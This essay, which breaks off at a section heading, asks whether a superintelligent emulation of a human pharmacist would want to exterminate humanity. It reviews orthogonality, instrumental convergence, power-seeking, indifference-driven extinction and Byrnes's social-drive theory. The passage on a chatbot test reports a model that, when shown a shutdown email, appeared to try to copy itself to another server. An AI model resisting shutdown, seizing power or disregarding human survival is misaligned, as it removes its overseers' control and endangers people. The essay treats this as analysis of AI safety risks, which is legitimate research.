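# Would a More Capable Agent with Human Social Instincts Want to Exterminate Humanity?

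## The question, and three ways an agent could come to kill everyone

AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether a machine much more intelligent than people would end up killing everyone. The standard examples are machines without human motives, such as a program that wants only to make paperclips. A narrower question is whether an agent with human motives would come to want humanity dead. This agent would think far better than any person, but it would feel sympathy, want approval, stick by its friends and dislike its enemies, much as people do.

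Suppose somebody scans the brain of a hospital pharmacist, an ordinary, decent woman who gets on with her neighbours and has never badly hurt anyone, and runs a working copy of it on a computer. Such a copy is usually called an emulation or upload, and is still hypothetical. It wakes with the pharmacist's memories, affections and grudges. It thinks a thousand times faster than she does, so each day gives it nearly three years of thought. When a friend takes ten seconds to answer a question, the wait feels like almost three hours. Nobody can arrest the copy or switch it off.

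The copy differs from the pharmacist in capability, meaning how well an agent can bring about what it wants. Capability includes speed, knowledge and power as well as intelligence. The copy's motives are the same as hers, at least on the first day. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) thought that a digital mind made from a human template might inherit the template's motives and keep some of them even after becoming superintelligent, though he warned that the copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them. An agent able to kill everyone doesn't necessarily want to, though people tend to confuse capability with motive. The pharmacist, for example, could poison many patients on any working day but has no motive to do so.

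The copy is a human-like agent, meaning its basic drives, including the social ones, work as they do in a typical person. A machine built from scratch could count too, since it doesn't matter what the agent is made of. Social instincts are the inborn drives that make other people's feelings and opinions matter to us, and they include spite as well as kindness. A motive to exterminate means wanting everyone dead, either as an end in itself or as a means to something else.

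### Hatred, usefulness and indifference

An agent could want humanity dead as an end in itself, out of hatred or an ideology that holds the world is better without people. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policy makers, found that nearly all careful accounts of superintelligence dismiss malevolence as something people read into machines by analogy with themselves. That is sensible for the paperclip maker, since there is no good reason to expect hatred to arise unprompted in a program. But the pharmacist's copy has the capacity for hatred because the pharmacist has it, so the possibility needs a serious answer for a human-like agent.

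An agent could also want people dead as a means to another goal. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It could use unlimited matter and energy for this, and it would have a reason to remove anything that might interfere, even though it bears no one ill will. He adds in a footnote that human beings might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

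Neither reason looks very strong for the copy. If nobody can stop it, nobody threatens it, unless people might build a second mind just as powerful. An agent only slightly ahead of its opponents would probably be more afraid, and so more dangerous for this reason. As for resources, one reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by the AI researcher Nate Soares, puts the extra resources an AI could get by killing people at between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. That is the writer's guess about an AI that has already taken over, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor before human bodies were worth much.

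An agent could kill everyone as a means to an end even if its motive were kindness. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, worries that an agent driven by sympathy alone might kill everyone and fill the universe with matter arranged to feel pleasure.

Finally, an agent could kill everyone without wanting to, because it was doing something else and did not care. The extinction of the sea mink is an example. The sea mink was the largest of the minks and lived along the rocky shores around the Gulf of Maine. Its size made its fur more desirable, and traders pursued it with dogs, dug it out of holes with shovels and crowbars, and smoked it out. People seldom saw one after 1860. The last two recorded kills date from 1880 and 1894, and the later animal may have been a large American mink. Nobody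 described the species scientifically until 1903, by which time it was probably extinct. Eden points out that nobody had set out to exterminate it; fur traders would have been better off with more sea minks.

The mink example is slightly imperfect, because the hunters did mean to kill each mink they killed, and only the end of the species was unintended. Eden's other comparison, an anthill in the way of a new motorway, is closer to what AI researchers usually have in mind. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die "as a side effect".

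The reply that doubts the resource motive also describes how these deaths could happen. An AI that developed its industry as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat, and keeping the Earth livable would delay it by perhaps a month. The writer puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at something like 50%, rather than 99%. A month's delay is trivial to an agent that cares about people even slightly, and it is hard to imagine the pharmacist refusing to accept it.

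An indifferent agent doesn't want anyone dead, so indifference is not a motive to exterminate. But such an agent could still kill everyone, so showing that the copy would never want humanity dead would not show that humanity was safe with it.

### Orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the moral circle

The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal matters only as a step towards a final one, as Häggström (2021) explains in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He allows exceptions: a very stupid system might be unable to hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that strongly wanted to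 be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not how likely they are. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) separates a strong version, on which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, from a weak one, on which each pairing is possible in at least one environment. Its counterexamples count only against the strong version. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) groups Bostrom with David Hume, who held that skill in reasoning about means is compatible with any end, and contrasts them with Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, who hoped that such reasoning might bring moral insight. If Bostrom is right, thinking a thousand times faster would not in itself give the pharmacist's copy a reason to hate anyone or make it kinder.

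Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would want the same means. Bostrom lists five: surviving, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring more resources. The wish to keep one's goals could be good news here, though readers usually take the list as bad news, because a copy that cares about people now has a reason to keep caring. It is doubtful how far this holds for a human mind, since Bostrom himself remarks that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift.

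In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that Bostrom's formulation slides from the claim that power would help with many goals to the claim that agents will pursue power, and then to the much stronger claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that most normal people find the prospect of world domination rather unappealing, and not just because they expect to fail. The pharmacist's case depends on this kind of claim about human motives. Thorstad offers it as common sense, without data, and almost none of the people who find world domination unappealing have ever had the chance to pursue it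 successfully.

The moral circle is the set of beings whose welfare an agent cares about. Byrnes thinks people are born with rough detectors for other humans, tuned to faces, gaits, speech sounds and soft touch. These reliably respond to family members and not to bacteria. People and cultures differ on the cases in between; only some care about the feelings of flies, for example. An agent can draw the circle too wide, as when someone worries about the welfare of teddy bears, or too narrow. Leaving people outside it, so that their suffering no longer counts, is called dehumanization. Byrnes also argues that motivation affects who is inside the circle, because people constantly decide, without noticing, whether to empathize with someone or shut them out, and they lean towards whichever feels better.

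Eden expects superintelligent beings to be more indifferent to humans the wider the gap in intelligence, citing the way people farm pigs. But pigs and sea minks differ from people in species as well as intelligence, and on Byrnes's account the inborn detectors would respond to the difference in species. The fur traders never cared about minks to begin with, whereas the pharmacist's copy starts out caring about most of humanity and would have to stop before it could treat people as the traders treated minks. The analogy with pigs can't settle whether the copy would stop caring if it did a thousand years of thinking per calendar year among people who, at that speed, take hours to finish a sentence.

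### Why researchers ask

Some of them hope to build something like the pharmacist on purpose. Byrnes works on brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AI that learns and plans by the same principles as the human brain, with a reward function (the part that determines what it finds rewarding) chosen by its makers. He proposes to start from the human social drives, chiefly what he calls Sympathy Reward, which makes it feel good when a friend is happy, and Approval Reward, which makes it feel good to be well thought of. He argues that if humans are capable of bringing about a good future, then a sufficiently human-like AGI probably is too, and if they are not, there was no hope anyway. He would leave out bloodlust and status-seeking.

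Others would prefer to emulate or enhance people. Eden found that writers on the subject usually present superintelligence as frightening if it comes from AI, but as hopeful if it comes from amplifying human minds, with people's descendants overcoming disease and hunger. That hope assumes that amplified humans would stay well disposed to unamplified ones. There is reason to doubt this, since Eden says in the same report that a superintelligence could be lethally indifferent whether it was artificial or posthuman.

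Public arguments about AI also often compare it with humans, and people draw opposite conclusions from the comparison. In films such as *The Terminator*, the machines hate and conquer as human beings might. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, answers that the drives for survival and dominance come from natural selection, which language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text) never went through, so they have no motivation to enslave or exterminate anyone. He thinks AI is safe because it lacks human-like drives, whereas Soares fears it because it lacks any concern for people. Human drives include both the wish to dominate and concern for others, and each argument considers only one of them, so neither shows what an agent with the full set would do. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* adds a practical point, arguing that the less human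 an AI's motives are, the harder people will find it to predict how those motives will apply in a new case. This favours human-like agents only if the behaviour we would predict from them is tolerable.

### What could count as evidence

No one can test this directly, because no such agent exists. There are several kinds of indirect evidence, which are useful for different things.

Theory can show that an outcome is possible, or that an argument for it fails. It can show whether intelligence alone would give an agent a reason to kill, and which social drives lead to care and which to hostility. It is a poor guide to how often any outcome would occur.

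Studies of young children can help show how early concern for others appears, and therefore how much of it could come from upbringing. Psychopathy is a lasting pattern of weak empathy, guilt and fear, usually with normal intelligence; psychologists call its childhood signs callous-unemotional traits. People with psychopathy give some idea of how a capable mind behaves when some of its social instincts are weak. Comparing more and less intelligent people could show whether harm rises or falls with intelligence, but only within the narrow human range. In an earlier essay, *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes says he would hesitate to extend even a robust pattern far beyond that range.

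Researchers can give one person power over another in a laboratory, but only at stakes low enough for an ethics committee to approve. History includes real mass killings, but it has no experimental controls, and the killers have only ever had power over some of humanity. People and groups who wanted everyone dead are worth studying even if there are very few of them, because one clear case is enough to show that human drives do not rule out the motive, and no number of kind people could prove the opposite. The rate still matters a great deal. If one person in a million would come to want everyone dead, making a single copy of the pharmacist would be far less dangerous than making a million copies of a million people when nobody could stop even one of them.

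Language models are the closest we have to an artificial agent with some human traits, and researchers can test them repeatedly. But they learned from what people wrote, which is not the same as having the drives that made people write it.

All of this is evidence about humans or about systems trained on their words, and the copy soon stops being either. Byrnes says that whatever we observe about people would also hold for an AI that was inside the human range in every respect, but he is sure that no AI will be. He thinks that to predict what an AI would do, researchers would first have to understand how social instincts and life experience combine to produce human morality, and he says the textbook that explains this has not been written yet.

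## Theory: whether intelligence alone supplies a motive

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2019) argues that intelligence is distinct from motivation, so a superintelligent machine would not necessarily want to rule the world. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. In humans it came from natural selection, which is competitive, so human reasoning "comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources". Pinker attributes this to a circuit in the brain of one species of primate, and sees no reason to expect it in every intelligent system. He thinks the common assumption that such a machine would seek power comes from human history, in which humans have domesticated or exterminated less intelligent animals and technologically advanced societies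 have enslaved or annihilated less advanced ones.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argue that intelligence does not generate a drive to dominate any more than horns do. They suggest that the link between intelligence and dominance would seem less inevitable to us if we had descended from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and only the males sometimes fight for access to females. They infer that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

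The evidence is rather thin. Two kinds of animal are too few to show how often intelligence and dominance go together, and the remark about powerful people comes with no data. But a few clear exceptions are enough to show that intelligence alone doesn't supply a drive to dominate, and female elephants look like one.

### An agent that inherits the urge

Pinker, Zador and LeCun wrote to reassure people about machines, but their argument also implies, though they don't stress it, that an agent with human drives would have the urge to dominate. The pharmacist's copy runs on a computer, but natural selection shaped the brain it copies. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on what natural selection can tell us about advanced AI, notes that an evolved intelligence may share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for power. It says optimists think evolved minds from distant galaxies might threaten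 us but minds we make would not. An emulation is a mind we make, but its motives evolved, so the optimists' argument offers no reassurance about it.

Heylighen rejects the orthogonality thesis's assumption that intelligence can be separated from values. He argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If he is right about evolved minds, the pharmacist's intelligence developed around her human wants, both her affections and her rivalries, and making her more intelligent would not easily detach it from them.

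Wanting to dominate people is very different from wanting to exterminate them, because someone who enjoys ruling others or being ahead of them needs them to exist. Rulers do kill people who threaten them, but nobody threatens the copy. On Zador and LeCun's account, greater intelligence shouldn't strengthen the urge to dominate, so the copy should be about as domineering as the pharmacist was. But it would have far more opportunity to act on that urge, and the pharmacist may never have learned how she behaves when nobody can stop her.

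LeCun would build AI with a drive to submit rather than dominate. Harrison Dupré reports in *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission* that LeCun claimed on Twitter that evolution gave people drives for dominance or submission, and that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". He pointed out that political and business leaders often have advisers smarter than themselves and don't feel threatened. When critics said that people had used such ideas to justify slavery, he denied believing in any natural hierarchy. His denial is hard to reconcile with his first post, though his engineering proposal doesn't depend on such a hierarchy existing. The comparison with advisers is a worse problem, because a president can dismiss an adviser, and people may not be able to do the same with a more capable AI.

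Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of modern AI, thinks making AI submit to humans won't work. Fortune (2025) reported in August of that year that he instead wants AI to have "maternal instincts" toward humans, like a mother's toward her baby. The mother is more capable, yet in a sense the baby controls her. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* recounts LeCun's reply that this was a simplified version of his own plan. LeCun wants to build in both empathy and subservience, along with many simple rules such as not running people over. He also observed that parental instincts lead people and many other species to protect helpless creatures of other kinds, even ones they might otherwise eat.

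Both men propose adding human social drives, and neither has shown how. Submission seems the less promising of the two for an agent like the copy. People mostly submit to those who can reward or punish them, and nobody can do either to the copy, so a drive that worked as it does in people would probably fade when it was most needed. If the makers strengthened the drive until it could not fade, the agent would be no safer than whoever gave it orders.

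### Power and indifference

The usual reply to Pinker and LeCun is instrumental convergence, which would give an agent a reason to seek power without any urge to dominate. Even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off. There is no good answer to this in Zador and LeCun's article. The robot has that reason without any instinct for survival, though they may well be right that a machine that never evolved has no such instinct.

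Hinton told Quanta Magazine, in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realize that it needs to survive. He had also cited a test of a chatbot as a sign that these systems "want to survive like we do". The researchers had instructed the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs, because nothing else mattered. They then showed it a company email saying that the company no longer wanted to promote renewable energy and was therefore shutting the chatbot down. The email also described how the chatbot might copy itself to a new server. The magazine's writer was sceptical, with good reason. The researchers had supplied both the overriding goal and the means of escape, so the chatbot's response is weak evidence of what intelligence would produce without them.

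The theoretical argument is better than that experiment, but weaker than people often suppose. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states it in terms of decision theory and finds at least some truth in it. But we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what it wants. A fortune is more useful than an army for some purposes and less useful for others. Thorstad examines the theorems meant to prove that agents tend to seek power, chiefly those of Alexander Turner and colleagues, and argues that they don't establish a version of that claim strong enough to support predictions of catastrophe.

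Tarsney does make an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because he thinks the argument supports stronger predictions about them. The pharmacist's copy is such an agent. But the coffee robot is dangerous because it wants only coffee, so it has no reason to accept even a tiny risk of failure for the sake of anything else. The copy wants many things, and quite a few of them, such as her sister's health or a friend's good opinion, require particular people to be alive. She has a reason to protect herself against being switched off, but she could do that by keeping backups. It is much harder to think of a goal of hers that killing everyone would serve.

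Pinker has a separate answer to worries about machines that pursue a single goal without regard for side effects. He calls these scenarios self-refuting because they require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but stupid enough to misunderstand what people asked for. He also says that intelligence includes choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals. This answer doesn't fit well with his distinction elsewhere in the essay between being smart and wanting something. If the two are different, an AI could understand what people want and still not want it. Its intelligence would help it balance conflicting goals, but it would weigh human welfare only if that were already one of its goals.

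Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers an AI that does not have human welfare among its goals. It burns the biosphere for fuel. Even if it finds the biosphere too trivial to use, it may enclose the sun to collect its energy, which would freeze the Earth. It also has a reason to get rid of people while they might build a second superintelligence that could compete with it. To the objection that humans haven't killed all the cows, Soares replies that we don't yet know how to turn a cow's parts into something more useful than a cow. He considers horses a better example, because their numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived and the remaining ones are kept because some people like horses.

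The argument is sound for an AI that is truly indifferent. Soares says repeatedly that this is the kind of AI he is describing, and that its indifference needs a separate argument. The case for indifference is strong for a machine with arbitrary goals but weak, at least at the start, for the pharmacist's copy, who cares about humanity roughly as a horse lover cares about horses. That might not be enough to protect humanity, though, since most horse lovers would not have stopped the spread of the car to keep the number of horses up.

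### Whether compassion grows with intelligence

Some people think a more intelligent agent would care more about others. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes this case in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, an October 2025 essay criticizing a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He accepts the orthogonality thesis in theory but argues that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. He says mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and earthworms, and also warmer and more compassionate. Humans, he says, are compassionate toward a broader range of creatures than most other mammals are, because greater intelligence lets them empathize with creatures unlike themselves. He also thinks a superintelligence is very unlikely to combine a deep understanding of the universe with narrow, pigheaded goals.

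The comparison between mammals and reptiles confounds intelligence with parental care. Mammals nurse their young, while most reptiles leave theirs to fend for themselves, so natural selection would have favored warm feelings in mammals whether or not they were intelligent. Zador and LeCun class orangutans among the most intelligent animals, yet orangutans live largely alone, which suggests that a species can become intelligent without becoming very sociable.

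Goertzel's comparison between humans and other mammals is more interesting, because people do sometimes care about whales and strangers on other continents. But the same intelligence lets people run slaughterhouses, and no other mammal has driven so many species to extinction. Whether compassion or cruelty seems to rise with intelligence depends on which examples we count. Researchers can measure whether more intelligent people do less harm, but species differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of intelligence.

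Goertzel's last piece of evidence is that people can influence language models' behaviour through training, which he takes to show that intelligence and values are intertwined. This seems to me to support both sides too easily, because if trainers can push a model's values in the direction they choose, they could presumably push them in a bad direction too.

Goertzel's view is more plausible for the pharmacist's copy than for AI in general. She already wants to be kind to people she understands, and greater intelligence might help her understand more of them. For a mind without that wish, understanding people better would only help it get what it wants, as it does for a con artist. Goertzel himself says that nothing can guarantee a good outcome and that we can't be certain AI won't cause human extinction.

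Even if compassion did grow on average, the worst minds might matter more than the average. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) proposes that beings more sentient than humans would have finer moral senses, and that their moral views would diverge more than ours do, so that the best of them would be better, and the worst more malicious, than anything we can imagine. The paper assumes both principles without testing them. But if the second is right, creating many such minds could be more dangerous than creating one, even if most of them were kind, because a single malicious one might be enough to kill everyone.

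### A toy model

A simple model helps to show how capability could matter even if it leaves an agent's motives alone. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes mean anything. Suppose that

net gain from killing = g − w − c

where g is what the agent gains by killing everyone, w is its concern for humans, and c is the cost and risk to itself. An indifferent agent has w = 0, and an agent that hates people has a negative w. The agent kills if the net gain is above zero.

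Let g = 10. A weak agent faces police, armies and likely failure, so c = 50. A very capable agent faces almost none of these, so c = 1. In the last column, the very capable agent can instead take nearly everything it wants and leave humans a small reserve, so killing them as well would gain it only 0.1 more.

| Concern for humans (w) | Weak agent (c = 50) | Very capable agent (c = 1) | Very capable agent that can leave a reserve (c = 1, g = 0.1) |
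|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (hatred) | −35: spares | 14: kills | 4.1: kills |
| 0 (indifference) | −40: spares | 9: kills | −0.9: spares |
| 4 (mild concern) | −44: spares | 5: kills | −4.9: spares |
| 20 (strong concern) | −60: spares | −11: spares | −20.9: spares |

All four agents behave alike while they are weak, so we couldn't learn which were safe by watching them at that stage. The hateful agent starts to kill once c drops below 15, the indifferent one below 10, and the mildly concerned one below 6. The strongly concerned agent never kills, even if c falls to zero. In every row, capability changed c but not w.

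The reserve makes a large difference to the mildly concerned agent, because a concern of 4 now has to outweigh a gain of only 0.1. It also protects people from the indifferent agent, but only because the loss from killing them, c, is still 1. If c fell below 0.1, the indifferent agent would kill them for the remaining resources. The reserve doesn't protect people from an agent that hates them, because its motive for killing them isn't their resources.

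It also fails if humans are a threat. Suppose people left alive might build a rival, and removing this danger is worth 6 to the agent. The gain from killing rises from 0.1 to 6.1, and the agent with w = 4 now has a net gain of 1.1 from killing everyone.

The model's biggest assumption is that capability doesn't change w. Pinker's separation of intelligence from goals supports this assumption, but Goertzel would deny it. Long isolation or great power might also change w, for better or worse, which the model doesn't cover. The model also doesn't explain why a person's w has the value it does, which depends on the social drives rather than on intelligence.

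### Whether slight concern would be enough

If sparing people takes few resources, an agent would hardly need to care about them to do it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks the whole dispute depends on this point. In his reply to Soares, he put the resources gained by killing everyone at between a billionth and a trillionth of the total. A trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend much more than that on things they care about only faintly, such as respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would let us be confident that an AI wouldn't care even this much about the civilization that made it.

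*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on the same forum, predicts that a superintelligence with slight concern for humanity would leave us alive and comfortable but without control of our future. It suggests that most people wouldn't let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources. It also argues that factory farming is a poor guide to how a superintelligence would treat us, because farmers make animals suffer to get something from them, and a mature superintelligence would want nothing from us.

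One commenter on that post objects that the agent must want people to survive enough to act on it. Leaving the Earth a sliver of sunlight might take about as small a share of a superintelligence's resources as a few dollars are of a billionaire's, and billionaires don't give a few dollars to everyone who wants them. The reply is that billionaires get far more such requests than they could meet, whereas there is only one humanity, and it is hard to overlook. Another commenter thinks the balance is fragile, since humanity would go extinct if the agent valued humans slightly less.

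A tiny fraction can also be a large amount. The same post estimates that an expanding civilization could reach about 4 billion galaxies, so a billionth of the total would be four galaxies. An agent that wanted as many galaxies as possible might care slightly about people and still prefer four more galaxies to letting people live. But an agent that gave a small share of whatever it had to each thing it cared about would let people live, however rich it became, even if it cared about them only slightly.

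People are mostly of the second kind. They give to charity, keep old letters, and don't usually treat everything they own as material for one project. The pharmacist also has no evident use for four galaxies, so her g is probably very small. Her concern for her friends and family is much more than slight. Given these numbers, I see little reason to expect her to kill everyone for resources on the first day.

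Soares has a better objection. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an optimized imitation instead of keeping the people who exist. Similarly, he argues, humans who set out to preserve nature might well alter it deeply, for example to end the suffering of wild animals. A human-like agent could do the same to us out of kindness. The pharmacist would not replace the people she is attached to, since nobody would trade a sister for an improved replica, but most of humanity are strangers to her.

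Christiano doesn't think people are safe just because sparing them would take few resources, either. He thinks that if humanity dies after an AI takeover, the most likely reason is that powerful AIs are fighting each other, since a delay of a few days can lose a war even if it would otherwise make almost no difference in the long run. A weak AI might also kill large numbers of people because it can't otherwise secure its position. The copy has neither problem as long as it is alone and unchallenged, but it might have both if there were also a copy of a different person, running just as fast and wanting different things.

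### Keeping people alive because they produce

An agent with no concern for people might still spare them if they made something it wanted. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) presents an economist's model of a superintelligence that puts zero weight on human welfare. The superintelligence has a goal such as making paperclips, for which it needs zinc, and humans own the zinc.

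If a government can punish theft severely enough, and finds it worthwhile to do so, the superintelligence buys the zinc it needs. If no government can punish it but rival superintelligences exist, people can move to whichever takes least. A superintelligence that steals everything then loses its producers, so it does better by taking only part of their output and leaving them enough to stay.

The most relevant case for the pharmacist's copy is the one with no government to fear and nowhere for people to go. The superintelligence can seize everything now and get S, but people will then have little reason to produce, and it will get only s in each later period. Or it can tax them and get a moderate T every period. Taxing is better if

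δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit received next period. A patient agent has a δ close to 1. With invented figures of S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5, the condition is that 95δ must be at least 70, so the agent taxes if δ is about 0.74 or higher. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers favour as a safety measure, could make powerful ones more predatory.

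Even a superintelligence with only one chance to take anything might pay people instead of stealing from them. People could threaten to produce just enough to live on, which would leave almost nothing to steal. The superintelligence might then do better by paying them in advance to produce zinc. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the superintelligence, can't escape it, and can't count on it to be patient.

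The argument's weak point is its assumption that people remain useful to the agent. Suppose the agent builds machines that supply as much zinc as it would have collected in taxes. After robbing everyone it still gets 30 per period, so s equals T, and the condition becomes 70δ ≥ 70. No δ below 1 satisfies this, however patient the agent is. Thompson's answer, in a footnote, is comparative advantage: even if the superintelligence is better than people at making zinc, its time is worth more elsewhere, so it gains by leaving the zinc to them. But people also need food, land and a breathable atmosphere, and comparative advantage doesn't ensure that they produce more value than they use up. The horses in Soares's example presumably still had a comparative advantage in something after the car arrived, but that didn't ensure their work was worth the hay they ate. The threat to stop producing has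 a similar gap, because the superintelligence can still take the mine even if it can't steal zinc that hasn't been made.

*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* offers a looser version of the economic argument. Humans have an incentive to look after bees because bees are useful, and an AI might keep humans for similar reasons, or because they might be useful later. A small benefit would be enough if keeping people took as few resources as Christiano thinks.

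An agent with a reason to keep people alive may still treat them badly. Thompson accepts that his reasoning applies equally to enslavement, since a patient slave-owner leaves slaves enough to go on working. The pharmacist's copy would have the strongest economic reason to keep people alive at the beginning, while it still depended on them to run power stations and make computer chips. Once machines could do this work more cheaply, people's survival would depend on whether the copy still cared about them.

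## Theory: how human social drives produce both care and hostility

The pharmacist's social drives make her care about other people, and they also make her able to hate them. Steven Byrnes thinks a single small circuit in the brain makes people suffer with their friends and enjoy their enemies' misfortunes. He wanted to know which parts of human motivation would be worth copying into an AI, but his account applies even more directly to the copy of the pharmacist, which would have all of them.

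### How a learning brain comes to care about someone

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The cortex and a few other areas start life knowing almost nothing and learn from experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem mostly follow rules that the genes specify. These rules include a reward function, under which pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and so on for dozens of inborn drives. People come to want things that have regularly preceded a reward, and stop wanting them if the rewards stop.

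The pharmacist feels bad when she hears that her colleague Zoe has failed an exam, so the learned idea of Zoe failing must somehow trigger an inborn reaction. This kind of caring is hard to explain, because genes can make pain unpleasant but can't contain a description of Zoe or of what failing an exam would mean to her. The cortex learns about Zoe and about exams, but it stores what it learns as unlabelled patterns that the brainstem can't interpret.

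Byrnes compares the brain's inborn detectors for other people to its detector for spiders. The brainstem has a crude detector that raises an alarm when something skitters like a spider, even if it is a centipede. Other parts of the brain learn which sights and thoughts go with the alarm. After that, a thought alone can set it off, as when someone says there is a spider behind you. In much the same way, when a detector for people fires, it switches on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking about a person". After some learning, just thinking of someone, say Zoe, switches on the signal, even if she is in another town.

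The next step is more speculative. Byrnes suggests that when the person signal comes on, the cortex stops tracking the pharmacist's own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second and represents only the feelings it associates with Zoe. If Zoe looks miserable, that means misery. The connections that already carry the pharmacist's own misery to the brainstem now carry this misery too, and because the person signal is on, it counts as someone else's.

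Two further quantities settle how the pharmacist feels about it. One is whether she regards Zoe as a friend or an enemy. The other is her physical arousal at that moment, which reflects how much seems to be at stake for her in dealing with Zoe. Byrnes draws circuit diagrams rather than writing equations, but roughly

reward = a × f × p

where p is how good or bad Zoe seems to feel, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is arousal. Take the invented values a = 0.5 and f = 0.8, and let p be −1 when Zoe fails her exam. The reward is −0.4, so the news is unpleasant. If f were −0.8, the same failure would give +0.4, and the pharmacist would be pleased. The formula leaves something out, because Byrnes thinks that crossing from friend to enemy also changes behaviour in kind. At the extreme negative end, people feel an urge to attack the person right away.

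### An afternoon with Zoe

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts these rewards by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether she is thinking about you at the time. This gives four rewards, and you could experience all of them in one afternoon at the hospital.

At lunch the pharmacist hears her friend Zoe laughing on the phone. Zoe hasn't seen her, but the sound cheers her up, and this pleasure is Sympathy Reward. Then Zoe hangs up, turns round and thanks her for covering a shift. The pharmacist feels even better now that Zoe is pleased with her in particular, and this pleasure is Approval Reward. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward needs no circuit of its own, because the inborn detectors respond most strongly when someone turns and looks at us, and a person who does that is usually thinking about us. Other people's feelings therefore affect us most when those feelings are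 about us.

At three o'clock the pharmacist learns that Zoe has blamed her for a dispensing error that Zoe made, and f turns negative. An hour later she enjoys watching through a glass door as the manager tells Zoe off. Byrnes calls this Schadenfreude Reward. When Zoe comes out, the pharmacist remarks loudly that some people ought to check their labels, and Zoe glares at her. At lunchtime that glare would have ruined the pharmacist's day, but now she finds it satisfying. This is Provocation Reward, which makes people want to pick fights with their enemies.

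Between lunch and four o'clock, the pharmacist had only changed her mind about whose side Zoe was on. She was just as intelligent as before, and her brain was following the same rules.

One reader objected that feelings are more mixed than this, since people feel compassion for wounded enemies and admire their rivals. Byrnes replied that we can switch between seeing someone as a friend and as an enemy within a second or two, depending on what we attend to. Someone who says that Genghis Khan killed a catastrophic number of people but was a talented leader probably switches halfway through the sentence. Byrnes may be right, but rapid switching could explain almost any mixture of warmth and hostility, which makes the theory harder to test.

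People can also feel Approval Reward when they are alone. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes says that imagining an admired friend's reaction gives a faint version of it, and he wouldn't be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He thinks this feeling is pride, and that it leads people to follow norms when nobody is watching. The psychologist Daniel Sznycer, who led a 2018 study of pride, similarly calls it "an internal reward" that draws us towards acts other people value, as quoted in Estrada's report on the study for the University of California, Santa Barbara.

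The norms can be almost anything, from honesty to ruthlessness, depending on what a person's friends admire. Approval Reward can even make people hostile towards someone who has done them no harm. Suppose Carol admires Doris, who values loyalty. If Carol gets angry at disloyal Ella, Doris will see that Carol values loyalty too, and Carol enjoys the thought of that. A reader pointed out that this couldn't explain how people first came to punish each other, because Doris must already know that anger shows what someone values. Byrnes answered that anger can start without any norms, as when two sisters want different dinners and their parents will buy only one. People then learn to read anger as a sign of what someone cares about.

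### What each reward would do in a very capable agent

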